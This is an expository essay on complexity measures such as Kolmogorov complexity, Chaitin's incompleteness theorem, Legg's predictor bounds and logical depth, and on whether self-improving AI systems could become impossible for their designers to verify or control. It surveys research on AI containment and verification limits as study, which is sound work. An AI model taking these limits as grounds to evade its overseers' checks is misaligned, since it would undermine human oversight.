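# Complexity measures for AI systems that outgrow their designers' understanding

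## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A complexity measure puts a number on how complicated an object is. The best-developed measures come from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. These measures gauge an object by the computer programs that can produce it. People debating artificial intelligence borrow the idea, often loosely, when they discuss recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design a better version of itself, which would design a better one in turn. A common claim is that such a system will grow too complex for its designers to understand, leaving them no way to verify that it is safe. Whether the claim holds depends on what "complex" means. Computer scientists have given the word several exact meanings, and a system can be complex in one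 sense and simple in another.

### Who makes the claim

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of a self-improving machine to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has done the most to connect this idea to the limits of understanding. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes John von Neumann's conjecture that machines above a critical size could build successors more complex than themselves. He expects a self-improving system's source code to be so complex that people would find it difficult or impossible to analyse fully. He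 also notes that a proof of safety covers one particular piece of code, so every rewrite needs a new proof, though he suspects that re-proving slightly altered code is easier than starting afresh. Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) states as a general rule that the more capable an entity is, the less likely anyone is to predict, control or verify it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they received. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, brings these arguments together and applies them to self-improving superintelligence as the worst case.

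Other writers have reached related conclusions in different ways. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue from the theory of computation that strict containment would require simulating the superintelligence, which is infeasible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. In the unrestricted case, no such gate can both reject every false improvement and accept every real one. With bounded evaluation and a finite number of proposals, exhaustive checking works. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, includes a complexity measure in the theorem and argues that any fixed verifier must fail to verify some safe behaviour whose complexity is above a threshold.

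The subject has moved into public debate because AI companies now use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company says full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic asks for tools to validate and verify the work of such systems. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, objects that the companies are handing research to increasingly incomprehensible AI. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, worries about systems that become harder to control.

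### Capability, understanding and verification

The claim conflates capability, understanding and verification, which need separate definitions. Capability is how well a system performs on tasks, whether or not anyone can explain or verify it. Understanding is the ability to predict or explain the system with the effort available. Verification is using a checkable proof to show that a system has a stated property, for instance that a controller never opens two valves at once.

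The definition of understanding needs the words "with the effort available". Without them, no deterministic program would count as beyond understanding, because a designer with unlimited time could predict its behavior by tracing it step by step. Sunehag (2026) makes the same point with chess in *From Grind to Grasp*: a novice may need long calculation to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once.

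A program can be capable and its choices obscure, even though the property that matters is easy to check. Suppose a program fits forty teachers into thirty rooms after a school's deputy head, working with pencil and paper, gave up. Nobody can explain why it put chemistry on Thursday afternoon, except that everything else then fitted. Yet a clerk can confirm in an hour that no teacher is due in two rooms at once. The clerk has verified only this timetable, not the program, so next year's timetable will need its own check.

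Understanding without verification is even more common. Yampolskiy notes that most software is sold without any attempt at formal proof. Its programmers can usually still explain what it does.

Sunehag discusses a much larger case from mathematics, in September 2026. Roughly 10,000 of OpenAI's agents, exchanging 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, produced a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so verification did not have to wait for understanding, contrary to the common claim. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that a solution produced inside an autonomous system, with its process hidden, would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag judges whether a proof improves understanding by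 whether readers get reusable ideas that reduce their work on related problems. Some of that followed quickly, as one paper built a further result on the theorem and another gave a more accessible account of part of the construction.

Understanding does not always fall as capability rises. Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff judged Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, while Claude also became much more capable. This is evidence about the code Claude writes, but it is little evidence about the neural network that writes it, which is harder to understand.

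Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability, which he restates in the 2022 paper, supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition. If the argument works, it rules out predicting exact actions. But a programmer can prove some facts about a program without predicting its exact actions, for example that a chess program makes only legal moves.

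His main argument against verification is that whoever or whatever checks a proof may make mistakes, so every checker needs another checker and we can never be certain. This regress is real, but it applies equally to every program, and the 2022 paper accepts that people can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The regress therefore cannot be what makes a self-improving system impossible to verify. Something else must increase between the tic-tac-toe program and the self-improving system, and it is usually called complexity.

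### Kolmogorov complexity

A string is a finite sequence of symbols, usually bits. Every computer file is a string, including source code and the trained weights of a neural network, so a measure defined on strings applies to a stored AI system. A program is a string that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine can simulate any other machine, given a description of it. Ordinary computers are universal except that their memory is limited.

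Fix a universal machine U and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, with no limit on running time:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), measures how short a program for x can be when it also receives y as input. It can exceed K(x) by at most a constant, since a program can ignore y, but it can also be far smaller. If y is last year's version of a piece of software and x is this year's, K(x|y) is at most about the length of the update file, however large the software is. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes C for this plain version and uses K for a variant whose programs must mark their own end. For a million-bit string, the two differ by at most a few dozen bits plus a constant.

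The definition appears to depend on the choice of U, and for short strings it does. Suppose a second universal machine V has a very short program q for x. Then U can produce x too, by running an interpreter for V followed by q. The cost is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The argument also works in the other direction, so the two machines' values never differ by more than a constant c that depends on the machines alone:

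|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

Theorists call this the invariance theorem. The constant may be large. If the interpreter is a million bits long, the theorem gives no useful information about a string of a thousand bits. But the choice of machine hardly matters for the weights of a large language model, which take up trillions of bits.

No string has a complexity much above its own length, because a program can always contain the string and print it. A string is incompressible if its shortest program is about as long as the string. Bédard shows by counting that nearly all strings are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So the share of n-bit strings that can be shortened by more than c bits is below 1 in 2ᶜ. For c = 10 that is less than one in a thousand, and for c = 20 less than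 one in a million. The same bound holds when the programs also receive some fixed y, so no body of background knowledge makes more than a small fraction of strings compressible.

Three strings of a million bits each show how the measure behaves.

The first is all zeros. In the programming language Python, sixteen characters are enough to print it, or 128 bits.

The second holds the first million binary digits of pi. They look random, and a method that uses only the frequencies of digits or blocks of digits will not shorten them. But a program can compute them from a formula, such as the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), so K is at most a few thousand bits. That series converges so slowly that a million correct bits would take roughly 2^1,000,000 terms, more than any physical computer could add. Faster formulas exist, but K would be just as low without them, because it does not depend on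 running time.

The third string records a million flips of a fair coin. By the counting argument, the chance that K is more than 20 bits below a million is less than one in a million, so in practice the shortest description is the record itself.

K ranks the coin flips far above pi, and pi only a little above the zeros. This ranking is right for information content but strange for difficulty of understanding, because there is nothing in the coin flips to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes a remark by Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

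### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules, and a computer can check its proofs mechanically. A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. Hasan describes the checker as a function that takes a statement and a candidate proof, and returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. A computer can also go through all possible strings in order of length and keep the valid proofs, so with unlimited time it would list everything the system can prove. A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true.

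Verifying an AI system, then, means finding a proof in a sound formal system that the program has some stated property. This can fail because the program has the property but no proof exists. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that for any consistent formal system strong enough for whole-number arithmetic, there are true statements that cannot be proved in it, and Chaitin later found such statements about K. Verification can also fail because a proof exists but is too long to find with available computers. People who say that complexity blocks verification could mean either problem, but more computing power helps only with the second. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides a given behavioural property for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs.

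### Four tests for a measure

To make the common claim precise, a measure of complexity would have to do four things.

The complexity measure should rise when a closed system becomes more capable. A closed system is a program that runs and modifies itself with no outside data or true randomness after it starts, such as one that begins with only the rules of chess and improves by playing against itself. It may use "random" numbers if they come from a generator that a short starting value fully determines. All of the program's improvement is self-improvement, so a measure that stays flat while it goes from beginner to champion does not capture what the claim is about.

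The measure should stay low for noise and memorised data, since storing a million coin flips or a telephone directory makes a system bigger but no harder to understand. This matters for language models because a correct answer may come from memorised text or, as Sunehag points out, from a method that saves work across a broad range of tasks.

A high value should mark a real limit on verification. Above some level, a proof of the property in question should either not exist or require more resources than the designers have, and the complexity being measured should be the reason. A general tendency for complicated systems to be hard to check is not enough.

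Finally, the measure should be possible to estimate, because a regulator or safety team could not act on a number that nobody can place within useful bounds. No program can compute K for every string. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but that limit may be very loose. An ordinary compression program, for example, leaves the digits of pi at close to a million bits, hundreds of times their true complexity.

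Besides K itself, the theory includes several candidate measures. Logical depth, which builds on work by Charles Bennett, is the running time of the fastest program for x whose length is within a few bits of the shortest. Sophistication is the length of the smallest model of which x is a typical member, so it excludes the random part of x. Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Levin complexity, Kt(x), is the minimum of program length plus the logarithm of running time over all programs that output x. Epiplexity is based on a two-part code, which describes data with a model of its regularities and the remaining bits needed to single out the data. It is the length of the model in the best such code that an observer with a fixed computing budget can use. Grasp, Sunehag's term, is the performance a system can reach at each work budget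 with a fixed amount of outside help. Conditional complexity can also serve as a measure if y stands for what the designers already know and x for the system they now have to understand.

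## Plain Kolmogorov complexity: the case that powerful systems must be complex

Kolmogorov complexity (K) is the obvious measure to try first, because there are few other ways to count information. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) proves that any measure with three modest properties agrees with K to within a constant. The properties are that no fixed program raises the value of its input by more than a constant, some procedure approaches the value from above, and roughly 2ⁿ strings have a value below n. Two theorems make K relevant to AI. Gregory Chaitin's connects K with the limits of proof, and one by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, connects both with capability. Together they make the best case that a powerful system must be complex and that its complexity can put it beyond proof.

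### A limit on proving complexity

Chaitin's theorem concerns statements of the form "K(x) > n", where x is a particular string and n a particular number. Nearly all long strings have high complexity, so many of these statements are true. But for any given formal system, there is some value of n above which it cannot prove any of them.

The proof grew out of Berry's paradox, a puzzle about language. Shen's version is "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words". The phrase itself has twelve words, so it seems to define the number in twelve words. Chaitin turned the paradox into a proof by contradiction by replacing English phrases with programs.

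Take a sound formal system F that can express statements about K, and choose a number L. Now write a program that goes through all the proofs in F, one after another, until it finds a proof of "K(x) > L" for some string x. It then prints that x and stops. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, adds up the length of such a program. The code that lists and checks proofs takes U bits, the number L takes about log₂(L) bits, and joining the parts takes a few more, here called k. Logarithms grow slowly, so for a large enough L the whole program is shorter than L bits:

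U + log₂(L) + k < L

Suppose U and k together come to 8,000 bits, and let L be 8,014. Writing 8,014 in binary takes 13 bits, so the program is 8,013 bits long. If F could prove that some string has complexity above 8,014, the program would eventually find such a proof and print the string. Because F is sound, the string's complexity would really be above 8,014, yet a program of only 8,013 bits would have printed it. That is a contradiction, so F contains no such proof and the program searches forever. Fewer than 2^8,015 strings have a complexity of 8,014 or less. Every other string has complexity above 8,014, but F cannot prove this for any of them.

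The argument does not require the theory to be sound. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) gives the theorem for any consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of whole numbers. If the search program printed x, the steps of its run would give a proof, even in a weak theory, that K(x) is low, which would contradict the proof that it is high. The paper also shows that a program can compute a suitable limit from a theory's axioms, but no program can return, for every such theory, a particular string whose high complexity is true but unprovable in that theory.

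Estimates of the limit are low. Shen roughly estimates it at no more than 100,000 bits for ordinary arithmetic or set theory. Chaitin, in *The Limits of Mathematics*, gives N + 2,359 bits for a formal system of N bits, using a particular programming language. Baez asked a programmer, Bruce Smith, who guessed a few kilobytes, most of it for checking proofs. The weights of a large language model take up far more bits than any of these estimates.

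The limit applies only to claims about specific strings. Baez points out that a formal system can prove that infinitely many strings have a complexity above any given level. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity far above 100,000, but by Shen's estimate neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove that a particular record does.

Anyone can prove that a string is simple by producing a short program that prints it, but nobody can prove that a string's complexity exceeds the limit. A safety team could therefore certify that an AI system is simple, but never that it is very complex. For a string of coin flips, the counting argument at least makes high complexity overwhelmingly likely. It gives the team no such assurance about trained weights, because they do not come from a fair coin.

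The theorem also applies only to statements about K. A proof that a controller never opens two valves at once need not involve the controller's complexity. Extending the limit to statements about behaviour requires a further argument, such as Hasan's 2026 theorem.

### The dispute over what the limit measures

In *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) thought his theorem showed, more broadly, that nobody could derive a theorem weighing twenty pounds from "ten pounds of axioms". He measured a formal system's weight by the length of a program that lists its theorems, a measure he called crude. If he was right, designers verifying a system would need about a million bits of axioms to prove a fact containing a million bits of information. The idea is still taught, for example by Bédard, who puts the limit on provable complexity at roughly the complexity of the theory itself.

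Taken literally, the rule that axioms cannot prove a theorem much more complex than themselves is false. Let N be a number whose binary digits come from a million coin flips. The statement "N + 1 = 1 + N" has a complexity of about a million bits, because anyone who has the statement can read N from it, but it is trivial to prove from a few short axioms. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, quotes Chaitin making this point in 1992 and adopting instead the weaker claim that nobody can both prove a theorem much more complex than the axioms and know that it is that complex. Salehi replies that this claim follows from the incompleteness theorem and is much weaker than the original principle.

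Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, blames a confusion between a sentence and what it is about. In an example he borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, Boston has some 800,000 inhabitants, but the word "Boston" has six letters. Chaitin's theorem limits the complexity that a provable sentence can attribute to something, not the complexity of the sentence itself.

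Even if the limit does not measure single theorems, it might still measure a theory's strength. A theory's characteristic constant is the lowest number that serves as its limit. ("Chaitin's constant" often refers to something else, the probability that a random program halts, which belongs to a result that Raatikainen treats separately in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*.) A theory that proves more has a characteristic constant at least as high. But van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength share one value. These theories lie between Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is strong enough for almost all of mathematics. There are infinitely many of them, but their constants can take only finitely many values, the whole numbers from Peano arithmetic's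 constant to that of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

Raatikainen showed that the constant depends on how one numbers the programs. He measures complexity by a program's place in a numbered list instead of its length. For any formal system, he can renumber the list so that the constant is zero. He gives the number 0 to the program that searches for a proof that some number has complexity above zero. If the search succeeded, program 0 would print that number, so the number would have complexity zero, contrary to the proof. So the search fails, and the system cannot prove that anything has complexity above zero. When he does this for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, every weaker theory down to Robinson arithmetic also gets the constant zero.

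Raatikainen can also make the constant as large as he likes by filling the early places in the list with programs that plainly never print anything and putting the first program that prints "1" after them. Elementary arithmetic is then enough to prove that 1 has enormous complexity. He grants that these numberings are bizarre, but denies that any single numbering is the natural one.

His remaining argument does not need odd numberings. To prove that a string has complexity above e, a theory must rule out every program up to e as a way of printing it. Some programs run forever, but the theory cannot prove it. The first such program in the list prevents the theory from proving any higher bound, and its position sets the constant.

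Suppose the constant of Robinson arithmetic is lower than that of second-order arithmetic, a theory more than strong enough for ordinary mathematics. Raatikainen adds to Robinson arithmetic a finite list of facts, each stating that a certain program never halts, until the two constants match. Adding one more such fact gives the extended theory the higher constant, yet it still proves hardly any mathematics. The complexity of the axioms is no better a guide to how much a theory can prove, since we can add any number of complicated definitions to a theory without proving anything new about numbers or changing its constant.

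Attempts to rescue Chaitin's principle have not succeeded. In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, proposed scoring a sentence by its complexity minus its length, which handles sentences like "N + 1 = 1 + N" that are complex only because they are long. Salehi found a counterexample. If a sentence S scores too high for a theory to prove, then "if a contradiction holds, then S" scores at most a small constant lower than S, yet every theory proves it because it is a truth of logic. If no sentence scored high enough for this argument, the principle would hold only because it never applied. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, tried a newer strategy and concluded that it also fails. He suggests reading the theorem as the drawback of a strong definition of randomness, under which people can no longer certify that a given string is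 random.

None of the critics disputes the theorem that, for a fixed programming language, a formal system of N bits cannot prove that a particular string has complexity much above N. Raatikainen objects that readers mistook this upper limit for the lowest possible one. He shows that if Chaitin's method always found the lowest limit, a program could decide whether any other program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For someone trying to verify an AI system, the size of the axioms is therefore a poor guide to what they can prove. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, for example, takes little space to state but proves far more than many theories with longer axioms.

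### Why a general predictor must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) linked K to what a system can do. Solomonoff had described an ideal prediction method that quickly learns any sequence pattern a computer could generate. The method is short and elegant, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a runnable program might be nearly as general and still simple.

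Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can write out, and defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest such program. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence, guesses the next bit and always halts. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again, even if nobody knows when that point has come. Legg's negative results are stronger because they hold even for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data.

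A simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is eventually all 0s, even if it starts with a billion random bits. Another small program can learn every sequence that repeats a block forever, however complex the block is.

But every predictor also fails on some sequence about as simple as itself. Legg builds that sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its guess. The predictor that always guesses 0 fails on an endless run of 1s. A predictor that first guesses 0 and then repeats the last bit it saw fails on 101010… The program that writes the sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so for any predictor p the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant. Randomising the guesses does not help. The program can estimate the predictor's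 probabilities and write whichever bit it rates less likely, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time.

The central result, Theorem 4.3, follows in two lines. Let Pₙ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and take some p in Pₙ. The sequence that defeats p cannot be among those it learns, so its complexity is above n. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c. Hence

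K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Legg shows that this bound is nearly exact by constructing such a predictor with about n + 2 log₂(n) bits. It stores one large number, h, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop producing output. At each step, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output to include the next symbol. It then bases its prediction on one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually, only the h programs that never stop can produce enough output, and the program that generates the true sequence is among them.

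The converse of the theorem is false, because a program padded with random bits has high K but no extra ability. The theorem also applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A chess program can beat every human player without coming close to that standard, so the theorem does not imply that it must be complex.

### When nobody can prove the power

Theorem 7.1 brings in proof, by the same route as Chaitin. Choose a formal system that can express the statement "p is in Pₙ". Write a program that searches through the system's proofs for a statement of this form, for a chosen n and any p, and prints the first p it finds. The program consists of a fixed part of a bits and the number n, so it is at most about a + 2 log₂(n) bits long. If the search succeeded, this short program would have printed a predictor in Pₙ, and both of the following would be true:

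K(p) ≤ a + 2 log₂(n) and K(p) > n − c

For large n, the two cannot both hold, so there is a bound m such that, for every n above m, the formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor is in Pₙ, even though infinitely many are. Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but his proof assumes that the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

With reasonable choices of formal system and machine, Legg expects m to be around 1,000 bits. That is small, about the length of a 125-character program. But the figure depends on those choices, and Raatikainen's renumbering gives reason not to treat any such number as a natural threshold. Legg's figure is also much lower than Shen's and Smith's estimates for Chaitin's limit, although Legg's and Chaitin's proofs rely on the same kind of search.

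Legg's argument depends on K, which must be higher for more general predictors, whereas Yampolskiy's regress of checkers applies equally to every program. A proof that a highly general predictor is that general would let a short program print it, which its high K rules out. Legg argues that the same reasoning covers systems that act, because an agent that learns to earn rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. He concludes that mathematicians cannot discover the most powerful predictors by proof, and that research on them must at some point become mainly experimental.

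The theorem shows that nobody can prove the predictor is as capable as it really is, but the common claim needs a different statement to be unprovable. A designer can still prove other things about the predictor, for example that it only ever outputs a single bit, if its final instruction allows nothing else. The theorem also doesn't describe how a system might become that powerful, and a closed system gains almost no Kolmogorov complexity however long it rewrites itself.

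### Sequences nobody could compute

Legg's own Lemma 6.2 makes Theorem 4.3 matter much less in practice. It shows that a single small predictor eventually learns every sequence that some program can write quickly enough, meaning that from some point on, the nth bit arrives in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps those that have reproduced the n bits and written at least one more, and it copies the next bit from the earliest of them in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the program that generates the sequence is always among those it keeps. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Any of these that writes a wrong bit or stops writing drops out, and any that keeps matching the sequence gives the right bit. So the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Legg adds that the result would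 still hold with a much faster-growing limit than 2ⁿ, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

An allowance of 2ⁿ steps to compute the nth bit is generous. The digits of pi meet it, and so does the output of any program that people could keep running for long. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex must therefore be ones that no program can compute within the allowance. Legg proves that such sequences exist. For any length limit, he combines all the predictors shorter than the limit into one, which always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, and then builds a sequence that the combined predictor keeps getting wrong. Every one of the short predictors therefore makes infinitely many mistakes on that sequence. But by Lemma 6.2, any program that computes the sequence must take more than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit for infinitely many n. At the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰,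 while a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

So plain K gives no reason why a system with unlimited time should need to be complex to learn the patterns of the real world. The small predictor is useless in practice, because after only 100 bits it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. It could also make mistakes for longer than the universe has existed and still count as having learned the sequence. The size of a large language model more likely reflects the need to answer quickly and to learn from limited training, and Legg's definition of learning includes neither requirement.

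Legg considers several ways to make the problem more realistic. If he limits only the time for generating sequences, the small predictor learns them all and the problem becomes trivial. If he limits only the predictors, all his negative results still hold, because the restricted predictors were already among those he considered. He thinks the only reasonable option may be to restrict both, and perhaps also to consider how fast a predictor learns, but he warns that this makes the analysis much harder.

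Part of the argument still holds after that change. Writing the opposite of a predictor's guess takes hardly longer than making the guess, so a fast predictor fails on a sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself and about as quick to compute per bit. Legg notes that a version of Theorem 4.3 therefore holds for complexity measures that count running time. This version is more relevant to predictors that people could run, and it needs a measure other than plain K.

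## Logical depth: complexity as the work behind an object

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, based a measure on running time, which K leaves out. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he asks what increases when a dead mixture of chemicals slowly turns into one with fish and green plants. This quantity should be low both for a crystal, whose atoms repeat one simple pattern, and for a gas, whose molecules lie at random. K is too high for the gas, as it is for coin flips, because an exact description has to list the position of every molecule.

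He also rejects several alternatives. Free energy, the energy that a system can turn into work, is higher in a vat of nitroglycerine than in a human body. The information that distant parts of an object share looks more promising, though it also fails. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal contain the same genome, but a hammer blow to a piece of glass instantly creates a great deal of shared information too, in a huge number of matching fracture surfaces.

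Bennett's guiding case is a flask of sterile nutrient solution. If one bacterium gets in, its descendants soon fill the flask. The first bacterium seems to add a great deal of complexity, and its millions of descendants very little. So the right measure should hardly change when something copies itself, and it should rise only slowly where nothing complex existed before. Bennett calls the second requirement the slow growth law.

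### The definition and its significance level

Logical depth is the running time of the fastest near-shortest program, and a significance level, s, sets how near to the shortest it must be. If time(p) is the number of steps that a program p runs for, the depth of a string x at level s is

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

The formula is based on the idea that a program is an explanation of its output. The shortest program requires the fewest assumptions, so the steps it executes are the most plausible history of the object. A string is deep if every good explanation of it involves a long computation.

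Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a slightly different version, in which x is "d-deep with s bits significance" if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Each of those s bits is an ad hoc assumption that a better explanation would not need. The two versions can classify some strings differently, but not the examples below, and the second makes the slow growth law easier to prove.

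The significance level works like the confidence level in a statistical test. At 20 bits, the hypothesis that x arose in fewer than d steps has a probability of about one in a million, roughly that of a fair coin landing tails twenty times in a row.

Bennett's definition also considers programs longer than the shortest one, because otherwise a tiny saving in length could change the depth enormously. Suppose the slow series for pi happened to make the shortest program, and a faster formula took 50 bits more. A measure based only on the shortest program would then make the digits of pi deeper than anything a physical process could produce. Under Bennett's definition, the faster formula sets the depth at any significance level above 50 bits.

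Even so, the choice of significance level can matter a great deal. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, construct an infinite series of strings, each with its own significance level, so that depth at those levels grows faster than any computable function. Raising every level by one bit makes the growth computable. A depth figure therefore means little without its significance level. It also means little for short strings, so Bennett wants strings longer than the few thousand bits that one simple universal machine needs to simulate another.

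### Shallow strings and deep ones

The million coin flips are shallow, because a program that prints a literal copy of them is almost certainly within a few bits of the shortest program that produces them. That copying program finishes in about a million steps, and no program can write a million bits much faster. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) calls a string shallow if its depth is hardly greater than its length, and uses a counting argument to show that nearly all strings are shallow.

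A million zeros are shallow for a different reason. Their shortest program is a tiny loop that runs quickly. Depth is therefore low for both very random and very ordered objects, as Bennett wanted for the gas and the crystal.

He suggests that the second million digits of pi might be a deep string. They look random, and the obvious short program for them has to compute the first million digits and discard them. But he adds that nobody has proved them deep, and with modern formulas an ordinary computer can produce two million digits in seconds, so any depth they have is small.

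A chess endgame table is a better candidate. It lists, for every position with only a few pieces left, whether the player to move will win, lose or draw with best play. Sunehag uses it to distinguish depth from K. The rules of chess determine every entry, so K is low, but filling in the table takes a lot of computation. A program can begin by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost one, and as lost if every move leads to a won one. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The program might be tens of thousands of bits long, but there are about three trillion ways to place just one set of seven different pieces on the board.

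Part of that work is writing out trillions of entries, so the table's depth is less impressive relative to its length. A sample of every three-millionth entry is a better example. It contains about a million results, and a literal copy of them needs at most 1.6 million bits. Printing the copy is fast, but even after compression it would probably be far longer than the program that computes the results from the rules. As far as anyone knows, that program has to compute much of the full table to obtain the sample. The sample would then be small and very deep.

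### The slow growth law

A fast deterministic process cannot make a deep object from a shallow one, and a fast process that uses chance is very unlikely to.

The proof is short when chance plays no part. Let y be a shallow string. Then some program p prints y in a small number of steps, d, and nobody can shorten p by as much as s bits. Let q be a process k bits long that turns y into z in t steps. Running p and then q produces z in about d + t steps. For z to be deeper than that, the joint program would have to be highly compressible. But anyone who has the joint program can cut p out of it, so a short description of the joint program also gives a short description of p:

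K(p) ≤ K(joint program) + c

The joint program is only k bits plus a constant longer than p. If someone could shorten it by more than s + k bits plus a constant, they could also shorten p by s bits, which contradicts the choice of p. So at a significance level of s + k bits plus a constant, z is no deeper than about d + t.

The length k matters because a process whose own code already contains a deep object can print that object at once. Any coin flips that the process uses also count as part of q, and in principle they could spell out a deep object. But by the same counting argument used for incompressible strings, the chance that the flips make the joint program compressible by a further j bits is only about 1 in 2ʲ.

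The limit of d + t is approximate, because machines differ in speed. In Bennett's example, one machine takes t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t, so the law holds only up to a polynomial in the running time.

Two strings can each be shallow but form a deep pair. If x is a deep string and r is a string of coin flips of the same length, changing each bit of x where r has a 1 gives a string y that is, on its own, as random as r. Both r and y are therefore almost certainly shallow, but the pair is deep because anyone who has both can quickly recover x. This only appears to break the law, since whoever made the pair needed x. An auditor of an AI system could therefore examine two files separately, find each one shallow, and miss the depth of the whole.

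Depth also has a version for infinite sequences. *Relativized depth* (2021) compares the length of the shortest program that produces the first n bits with the length of the shortest that does so within a time limit. A sequence is deep if the gap grows without bound for every computable time limit. By this definition, random sequences and sequences that a program can write out bit by bit are shallow, while the sequence that records which programs halt is deep. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) proves the slow growth law for infinite sequences more directly than earlier work. But a closed system can only produce sequences that a program can write out, so its output would be shallow by the infinite definition however long it ran, and only the finite version can distinguish stages of its development.

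### What the law means for a self-improving system

Suppose a closed system starts from a program of 10,000 bits and runs for some number of steps up to 10³⁰. Its final state may fill trillions of bits, but running the starting program for the right number of steps reproduces it, and that number takes at most 100 bits to write down. So a program of about 10,100 bits produces the final state in about the time the system ran. No program can be shortened by more than its own length, so at any significance level much above 10,100 bits, the state is no deeper than the computation the system has done. If the starting program has little redundancy, a significance level of a few hundred bits is enough for this limit to hold.

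For physical systems, Bennett recommends showing that a computer can simulate the system in t steps, then using the slow growth law to conclude that the result is unlikely to be much deeper than t. For a closed AI system, the record of computing time supplies t. A system that has run for a day cannot have gained the depth of a century's computation on the same hardware, however it rewrites itself. Depth can still grow far more than K, which can grow by only about 100 bits in this example.

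Logical depth depends on how we count computation. The work a thousand agents do in an hour would take a thousand hours on a machine that runs one step at a time, but about one hour on a parallel machine.

The law only limits how fast depth can grow, so a long run may still leave a shallow result. Isotopes in old rocks show their age, but Bennett calls the rocks shallow if a computer could reproduce the ageing quickly, because so little happened to them. Depth can also fall. When the bacteria in the flask die and decay into carbon dioxide and water, the flask becomes shallow again. A program can also lose depth by overwriting the results of its earlier work.

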